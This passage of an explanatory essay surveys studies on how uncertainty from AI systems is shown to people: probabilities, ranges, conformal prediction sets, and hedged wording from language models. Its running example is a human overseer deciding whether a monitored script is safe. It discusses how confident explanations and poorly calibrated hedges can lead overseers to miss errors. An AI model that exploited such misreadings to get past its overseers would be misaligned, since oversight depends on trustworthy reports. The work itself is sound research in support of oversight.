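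A student who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%, so students who saw probabilities did no better than copying. Yet the probabilities contained information they could have used. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been under an automatic rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the student's own. Accuracy would have risen to 69.5%, mainly because students had rejected many correct answers that the AI gave with high confidence. The researchers calculated this after the experiment and didn't test the rule on a new group, so it may be less accurate elsewhere.

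Students struggled to correct the AI's mistakes on these puzzles because, even when they distrusted its answer, they still had to find the right one among seven others. An overseer who correctly distrusts the statement "this script is safe" doesn't have to search for another answer. Better warnings might therefore help overseers more than they helped the students.

On the LSAT questions, showing probabilities didn't help. The language model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so people could rarely use them to spot errors. Its written explanations worked much better, perhaps because people can find the flaw in a bad argument more easily than in a bad number. But explanations can also raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In a smaller puzzle experiment with 27 students, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation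 or heatmap as well raised their confidence but left their accuracy about the same.

Better-calibrated probabilities may not be enough to help people rely on AI appropriately. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked members of the public to judge whether spots in 15 photographs were skin cancer. Correcting the AI's probabilities to match its record more closely had no significant benefit by itself. When the researchers expressed the corrected probability as a frequency among similar cases, people adjusted their reliance more appropriately and were less inclined to stick with their first opinion.

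For the script, a frequency might be "70 of 100 scripts with scores like these were safe". A developer could honestly write that only with a record of how such scripts turned out, and candidate truth features usually lack one. A range is also awkward to express as a frequency, because "between 35 and 95 of 100 such scripts are safe" could suggest that the share varies between batches of scripts, when it is actually unknown.

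### Planners who became less confident

People can also find an interval hard to read. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool on 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses. The tool forecast how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent. Everyone used three versions of it. One showed the forecast as a line, another added a shaded band for the 95% prediction interval, and the third also compared past forecasts with what had happened.

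People's average confidence in their decisions was 5.00 out of 7 with the line, 3.94 with the band alone, and 4.44 with the band and the past forecasts. Only the difference between the line and the band alone was statistically significant. Confidence was not significantly related to how well people answered questions about the forecast. They could identify the days that needed a change of plan almost perfectly with or without the band.

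They had much more trouble with the band itself. Rollwagen and colleagues asked people to list the days with the least certain forecast of absences, and scored each list from 0 (no correct days) to 1 (a perfect list). The average score was 0.31. Many people chose the day when the band was highest instead of the day when it was widest, even though an information button explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty. An overseer who sees a chart of several scripts could make the same mistake and judge a script with a bar from 91% to 96% to be more uncertain than one with a bar from 35% to 95%, because the first bar reaches higher.

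The lower confidence may be appropriate, since people who had taken the line as certain had reason to become less sure. We can't tell from the study whether they became too unsure, because Rollwagen and colleagues drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, and no real shifts depended on the answers. Several participants couldn't see what to do with the information. One asked, "What do I do with the uncertainty?" Another said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan for spare staff. A monitoring system could give that kind of advice with the range, such as recommending that a programmer read the script before anyone runs it on the main server.

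### Sets of answers with a guarantee

An AI system can also report a conformal prediction set, which is a list of possible answers. The method guarantees that a chosen share of these lists, such as 90%, will contain the right answer. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the most common way to build these sets.

Suppose a developer has 99 scripts that experts have classified as safe or unsafe, none of which the monitoring system saw in training. For each script, the developer records how far the system's probability for the true answer fell short of 100%. If the system gave a script a 70% chance of being safe, the shortfall is 0.30 if the script is safe and 0.70 if it is unsafe. For 90% coverage, the developer takes the 90th smallest of the 99 shortfalls, say 0.62, as the cutoff.

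For a new script, the set includes every answer whose shortfall would be no larger than 0.62. With a score of 70% safe, "safe" has a shortfall of 0.30 and "unsafe" has one of 0.70, so the set contains only "safe". With a score of 55%, the shortfalls are 0.45 and 0.55, so the set contains both answers. If $\alpha$ is the error rate that the developer is willing to accept, here 10%, the method guarantees that

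$$\Pr(\text{the set contains the true answer}) \geq 1-\alpha$$

This works because the shortfall of a new script from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The system's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. If they are poor, the sets will contain more answers, but 90% of the sets will still include the right one.

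The guarantee is an average over all scripts, but an overseer has to decide about each one individually. Suppose the system labels 60 out of 100 scripts "safe or unsafe", which is always correct, and the other 40 "safe". If 30 of those 40 really are safe, the sets contain the right answer for 90 scripts out of 100, as the developer promised. But a script labelled "safe" has only a 75% chance of being safe. An overseer who took the 90% to apply to that script would approve it for the main server, where the threshold is 83%, and lose an average of 2.5 hours instead of the 1.5 lost by rejecting it. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers who apply the method sometimes make the same mistake by describing its guarantees as personalised.

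They also object that a set doesn't show which of its answers is more likely. Their example has three possible states, which could be three illnesses. Before any test, illness A has a probability of 1/2, B of 1/3 and C of 1/6. An AI system then reports the set "B or C" with 95% coverage. A doctor who keeps the original odds between B and C, and reserves 5% for A, will put B at 63% and C at 32%. A doctor who treats the listed answers as equally likely will put both at 50%. The two doctors could reasonably choose different treatments. With a calibrated probability for each illness, a doctor who had no information beyond what the system used could choose the treatment with the lowest expected loss.

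A set is more useful to someone who wants protection against the worst case. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that such a person, knowing only the set and its coverage, should treat the listed answers as the only possibilities and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. If the set for a script is "safe or unsafe", approving it on the main server could lose 10 hours and rejecting it could lose 2, so the overseer should reject it. On the test server, either mistake loses 4 hours, so the set doesn't favor either decision, whereas a calibrated 70% probability that the script is safe would favor approval.

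Sets are more useful when there are many possible answers. A short list saves an overseer a lot of work when there are a thousand possible labels, but a yes-or-no question has no long list to shorten. In an image-labelling experiment that Hullman and colleagues describe, some participants chose a label and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to decide which labels to consider. Doctors in another study said they would use sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous.

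Hullman and colleagues also point out that people often supervise AI systems because they have information the systems lack. An overseer may know, for example, that the script's author has just left the company on bad terms. Neither the coverage guarantee nor a calibrated probability accounts for that information. Hullman and colleagues suggest that designers start from the decision maker's needs, such as low losses or small sets, and then get as much coverage as they can within those limits.

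Conformal prediction also can't solve the problem that produced the script's range, because it needs cases with known answers. A developer who had 99 classified scripts could already use them to find out which candidate truth feature predicts best. The classified scripts would have to be like the new ones, too. If experts could only classify simple scripts, the guarantee wouldn't cover the complicated ones, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with.

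### Intervals that nurses liked

In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025) used a version of conformal prediction to put an interval around a model's estimate of the probability that a person had a urinary tract infection that day. The model used data from sensors in the homes of eight older people, which recorded activity such as night-time trips to the bathroom.

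The researchers compared this calibrated interval with a simpler one they called naive. The naive interval came from a collection of decision trees that each gave a probability. It extended one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out those probabilities were) on either side of their average. This is similar to an interval report, and for the script's three scores it would run from about 45% to 95%.

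Ugwu and colleagues asked 42 nurses to rate plots of each format on clarity, trustworthiness and usefulness. The nurses disagreed about single probabilities, but most disliked the naive intervals and liked the calibrated ones.

The calibrated intervals were also narrower, averaging 20 percentage points rather than 60, so the nurses may have been responding to the width rather than the calibration. One nurse wrote that they would be more inclined to use the tool for diagnosis if the range were smaller. Nobody measured whether either type of interval improved decisions about patients.

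The narrow intervals were also probably less reliable than Ugwu and colleagues intended. Their method places a marker at 25% for a day without an infection and at 75% for a day with one, and 90% of intervals are supposed to contain the correct marker. The markers are 50 points apart, so an interval of typical width can contain only one of them, and it will miss the correct one whenever the system gives the wrong answer. The system answered "I don't know" on 22% of days and was right on 72% of the others. Even if every interval on the "I don't know" days contained the correct marker, only about 78% of all intervals would contain it.

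A range that fully reflects the uncertainty in one patient's predicted risk can be very wide. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk of ovarian cancer and compared their estimates for the same 100 women. The models differed in their method, in how they measured the tumors, in the hospital that supplied the data and in the sample of patients. When only the sample varied, with 10,000 patients in each, the middle 95% of estimates for one woman spanned 4 percentage points on average. When everything varied, the average span was 39 points, and for one woman it was 99. Larger samples greatly reduced the variation from sampling alone but hardly affected the overall variation. The models were still good, on average, at distinguishing women with cancer from those without it.

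These wide ranges didn't always make the decision difficult. Doctors commonly use a 10% risk as the threshold for treating such a tumor as suspicious. For the average woman, only 11% of the models put the risk on the opposite side of that threshold from the majority. A count of the models on each side shows this agreement, while a range's two endpoints don't.

### When an experiment can call a decision biased

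Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experimenter is justified in calling a decision biased, such as acting on one end of a range, only if the participant had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know their options, what might turn out to be true, and how many points or dollars each combination is worth. They also need to know enough about how the display relates to the truth to calculate how likely each possibility is.

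The researchers can then compare each decision with the best response, which is the choice with the highest expected payoff given what the participant saw. This may not be the choice that turns out best. For example, taking an umbrella because of a 70% chance of rain may be the best response even if the day stays dry.

Most studies don't meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them the task had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best response, and three of those 10 did so only in some conditions. Many also paid people by one rule and judged them by another, or paid everyone the same.

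A participant's response to a range can't be compared with a best response if nobody has explained the consequences of each choice or where the range came from. For example, a participant who sees "35% to 95%" and approves the script for the main server may have a sensible reason to trust the highest score, as Smithson's objection to treating the midpoint as neutral suggests.

Now suppose the experimenter explains the costs and says that the range covers three scores, each equally likely to be the right probability. The participant can't see the middle score, but it must lie between 35% and 95%, so the average of all three must lie between 55% and 75%. Therefore the best response is to reject on the main server, where the threshold is 83%, and approve on the test server, where it is 50%. An experimenter could fairly call the opposite decisions mistakes. If the costs made the threshold 65%,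 though, the best response would depend on the hidden score, and neither decision would show a bias.

Even a clear mistake can have several causes. A participant who rejects the script on the test server may have already believed that most scripts are dangerous, or may have read the range as "35%". They may also have read it correctly but given it too little weight against their earlier belief, or concluded that the chance was 65% without seeing that this favors approval. Hullman and colleagues recommend asking participants for their probability as well as their decision, and rewarding them with a scoring rule under which honest answers earn the most. If the participant answers "65%", they made the mistake when choosing the action, and a clearer range won't correct it.

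They also recommend calculating in advance how well an ideal participant would do with each display. For the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, that calculation would probably have shown almost no difference between a single probability and a range, because both kinds of mistake counted equally and the width of the range would have changed few decisions. A test of ranges for overseers would need to count one kind of mistake more heavily than the other, or let participants pay for an investigation before deciding.

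## Hedged answers from language models

When an overseer asks a language model whether a script is safe, the model will probably answer in words rather than with a percentage. If it is unsure, it may hedge, weakening the claim with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or "probably". In experiments, some hedges made people rely less on wrong answers. But readers can rarely tell from a hedge how likely the answer is to be right.

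### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Everyone could search the internet, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine adapted from a real one built on a language model. Four of the fictional engine's eight answers were right.

One group saw these answers without hedges. The other two groups saw a hedge at the start of a randomly chosen half of the answers. One of these two groups read first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other read impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

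| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy, compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had similar but smaller effects, which could be due to chance. When Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds directly, the only clear difference was that people who read first-person hedges were less willing to use the system (2.91 compared with 3.36 out of 5).

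The impersonal hedge seemed to lower agreement with individual answers more than the first-person hedge did. Agreement fell from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones with the impersonal wording, and from 79.5% to 73.4% with the first-person wording. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people doubt the whole system, including its unhedged answers. Their comments fit this explanation. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. The impersonal wording may be the better choice for overseers, who need a hedge that lowers their reliance on doubtful answers without affecting their reliance on the others.

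The hedges in this experiment carried no information, because the researchers attached them at random to right and wrong answers. People became more accurate because they relied less on a system that was wrong half the time. With a better system, random hedges could make people less accurate. The impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same, the hedge would help only when fewer than about 57% of the hedged answers were right. A model that hedged mostly when it was wrong would meet that condition.

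The strength of a hedge also affects how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These rates are not comparable with the agreement rates above, since many of Kim and colleagues' participants would have given the same answer as the AI anyway.

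The ranking mostly makes sense, but small changes of wording could matter a lot. "I'm pretty confident it's" scored 84%, 32 points above "I'm pretty sure it's". (The rates all come in steps of 4 points, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so chance may explain part of the gap.)

### Confident and hedged explanations

A model can also hedge in the reasoning behind its answer. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people one social situation each, with a picture, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some skipped a necessary step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. The researchers varied the tone by adding hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" or confident phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt".

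People reported an error in the reasoning 50% of the time when the tone was hedged, 47% when neutral and 41% when confident. Only the drop from neutral to confident was clearly more than chance, so this is evidence against confident wording rather than for hedging. The percentages include people who read sound reasoning, 16% of whom reported an error anyway, so a confident tone may also have prevented some false alarms.

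Tone hardly affected how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Whether they noticed an error in the reasoning mattered more. People who missed an error rated their agreement at 4.1 out of 7 on average, close to the 4.2 for sound reasoning, while those who caught one averaged 3.3.

Skipped steps were the hardest errors to spot. People flagged 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, and the effect of a confident tone appeared largest for them. For the script, a similar error would be the explanation "this script clearly only deletes temporary files", which leaves out a later line that deletes a customer database. The participants had only the picture and a description to check against. An overseer could find the line by reading the script, but a confident explanation may make reading it seem unnecessary.

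### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part of the answer is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more precise markings, using numbers and colours instead of hedges, on 192 people. It used medical questions like Kim and colleagues', and the AI was again right half the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each argument. A third saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no information about uncertainty.

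Shading words to show the model's uncertainty made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty. Agreement rose by about 6 points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the shading didn't help people tell the two apart. One reason may be that the shading was based on the probability the model gave each word as it wrote, which depends partly on phrasing. A model that could equally well write "doctor" or "physician" may give each a middling probability, even though neither is wrong. The shading may also have made the unshaded words look reliable.

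The diagram of arguments left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. People clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised "all key information". People who saw the diagram were also less confident in their own answers. Lower confidence with less checking is bad for oversight, because one purpose of showing doubt is to get someone to read the script.

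None of the markings significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. The markings differed in how uncertainty was calculated as well as in how finely it was shown. The scores for whole answers and for arguments came from asking the model how uncertain it was, while the shading came from word probabilities. A different way of calculating the scores might have changed the results.

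Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *U-Lens* that "seeing uncertainty is not the same as managing it". Their tool ranks the doubtful passages in a long answer and gives each one context and options for responding. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient than confidence cues alone did. It would also partly address the ward planner's question about what to do with the uncertainty.

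### Percentages, labels and sentences

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which compared several ways to show a chatbot's confidence. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one answer, right or wrong, about caring for a houseplant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood-pressure drug. Some answers came with a "high" or "low" confidence label, and others with "85%" or "30%". Others had source icons and a sentence saying, for example, that plant experts agreed, or that few sources gave the same instructions and the reader should double-check. One more group saw only source icons, and another saw no indicator.

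People rated answers marked with high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those marked with low confidence 3.62. This difference is tiny given that the markers were meant to separate something like 85% from 30%, and Warren and colleagues found no sign that it depended on the format. Before people learned whether an answer was right, they trusted it slightly less with a percentage than with a plain label, but afterward the format made no measurable difference to trust.

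This is weak evidence about hedges in particular, because the sentences appeared alongside source icons and some included advice to check. Each participant rated one screenshot and made no decisions. An overseer who has to act on "30%" might take it more seriously than someone who is only giving an opinion.

Interviews with eight AI users suggest another reason for the small effect. Most preferred percentages to labels, but they disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or how closely the answer matched its source. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

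If a model says of a 100-line script that it is "85% confident it's safe", an overseer could take this to mean that there is an 85% chance the script does no damage, or that 85 of its lines are harmless. On the second reading, the other 15 lines are harmful, which would be a reason to block the script on any server.

### From a score to a word to an estimate

Before an overseer can compare a hedge with an approval threshold, two translations have to go well. The model has to turn its internal score into a word, and the overseer has to turn the word back into a probability. If $p$ is the score, $w$ the word and $q$ the overseer's estimate, then

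$$w = f(p), \qquad q = g(w)$$

The overseer's estimate matches the model's score only if the overseer's translation of words into probabilities, $g$, reverses the model's translation of scores into words, $f$. The reversal can't be exact, because the model has many more possible scores than words to express them.

To see what can go wrong, suppose an overseer reads "likely" as 66% and "very likely" as 85%. These are the average human readings in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compiled them from earlier psychological research. The main server's approval threshold is 83%.

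| Model's score | Model's word | Overseer's estimate | Best decision at the score | Overseer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | "very likely" | 85% | reject | approve |
| 88% | "likely" | 66% | approve | reject |

If the scores are calibrated, the first mistake wastes an average of 1.6 hours and the second about 0.6 hours. Neither word choice is absurd, and the overseer reads both words as most people do.

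A model's misuse of a phrase and an overseer's misreading of it can also cancel out. Suppose a model says "very likely" when it means 70%. Many readers of climate reports take the phrase as less extreme than its official meaning in those reports, and an overseer who does the same might also estimate 70%. The overseer would then make the right decision by luck. If a developer taught this overseer the official meaning without changing the model, the overseer's decisions would get worse. Testing the model's choice of words and the overseer's reading of them separately is therefore not enough.

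### How models choose probability words

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) isolated the step from numbers to words by giving each of nine models sets of 100 probabilities, presented as another system's repeated predictions of the same event. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

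Most models usually chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again. The researchers then calculated what they call a calibration score, which runs from 0 to 1. It mainly measures whether higher numbers get stronger phrases, with a penalty for phrases that a model never uses. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and the next best model scored 0.78.

A model could put the phrases in the right order and still overstate every likelihood, so the researchers also compared the models' choices with published definitions, including the IPCC's. GPT-5.4's phrases were off by an average of 8 percentage points, while most of the other models' were off by 24 to 41. The errors tended to be overstatements. With a model as good as GPT-5.4, readers may introduce more error when they interpret a phrase than the model does when it chooses one.

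The models were much worse at choosing phrases for uncertainty. None scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. They mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" however spread out the probabilities were. Giving them precomputed summary statistics didn't help.

The test may be a little harsh, because none of the spreads was very wide. From the settings that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report, the middle 95% of the probabilities would span about 27 percentage points in the widest case and 3 in the narrowest. "Somewhat certain" reasonably describes many of these. When the researchers measured the spread differently, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Nobody tested a spread like the script's 60-point range, but if a model described that range as "likely, somewhat uncertain", an overseer could not recover the 35% or the 95% from those words.

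When a model answers a question, it isn't given a probability to put into words. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested whether models hedged more when their answers were wrong. They used software trained to imitate human readings to convert each answer's wording into a confidence score. They then calculated the AUROC, which in this case is the chance that a random right answer scored as more confident than a random wrong one. The table shows the AUROC for three of the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

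| Model | Ordinary wording | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a numerical confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Without special instructions, most models' hedges were only slightly better than guessing (0.50), though GPT-5 mini was an exception on these questions. Telling the models to hedge when unsure usually helped. Neither hedging in words nor hedging in numbers was always better, so a developer would have to test the model that overseers use.

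Duan and colleagues found that how people read hedges can be a poor guide to a model's accuracy. They scored the hedges of GPT-4o, an older model from 2024, with their list of average human readings. On school mathematics problems the AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing, so GPT-4o's wrong answers tended to sound slightly more confident than its right ones.

They then fitted a new weight to each phrase, choosing the weights that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers were right. On the mathematics problems, this raised the AUROC to about 0.60. On science questions, "almost certain" got a weight of 0.68, whereas people read it as 92% on average. "Very likely" got 0.36 (people read it as 85%), and "likely" got zero (66%).

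The fitting procedure averages the weights of all the phrases in an answer and pulls the weights of similar phrases together. The weights are therefore not the probabilities that GPT-4o expressed, and the weight of zero for "likely" doesn't mean that every answer with "likely" was wrong. The order of the weights is more informative. "I think" got 0.71, about twice the weight of "very likely", although people read "very likely" as the stronger phrase.

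GPT-5.4's near-perfect ordering is consistent with this result, because GPT-5.4 is a newer model and was given the probabilities, whereas GPT-4o had to judge its own answers before choosing a word. GPT-4o may therefore have gone wrong before the first translation, by estimating its own accuracy poorly. Tao and colleagues' results suggest that some models do have useful information about their accuracy but don't express it unless asked.

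### Whether hedges are easy to understand

Kim and colleagues cite research in which people often preferred words to numbers and found words more intuitive. Mei and colleagues suggest that verbal cues may be intuitive because they resemble ordinary conversation.

People do seem to understand easily that a hedge means an answer needs checking. When Kim and colleagues asked 186 people why the system had expressed uncertainty, 102 attributed it to the system's inability to answer the question, for example because information was missing or conflicting. A few thought the system was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. Participants who read first-person hedges also reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers, compared with 23% of the unhedged ones.

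A hedge is much less clear as a statement of probability. Tao and colleagues collected five ratings of how confident each of 10,000 hedged sentences sounded. They discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average that careful raters gave to sentences of the same intended strength. Only about a quarter of the ratings remained, and only 1,622 sentences still had three or more. Careless raters probably account for much of this loss, but Tao and colleagues also accept that careful readers can differ. They think both 30% and 70% are reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". If a model wrote "I believe the script is safe", those two readings would lead to opposite decisions on the test server.

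The interviews about "85% confident" show that numbers can be ambiguous too, but their ambiguity is easier to fix. A developer can write "85% chance that this script does no damage", which rules out most of the other meanings. A reader of "I believe the script is safe" doesn't know the probability, and the developer can't supply it without adding a number.
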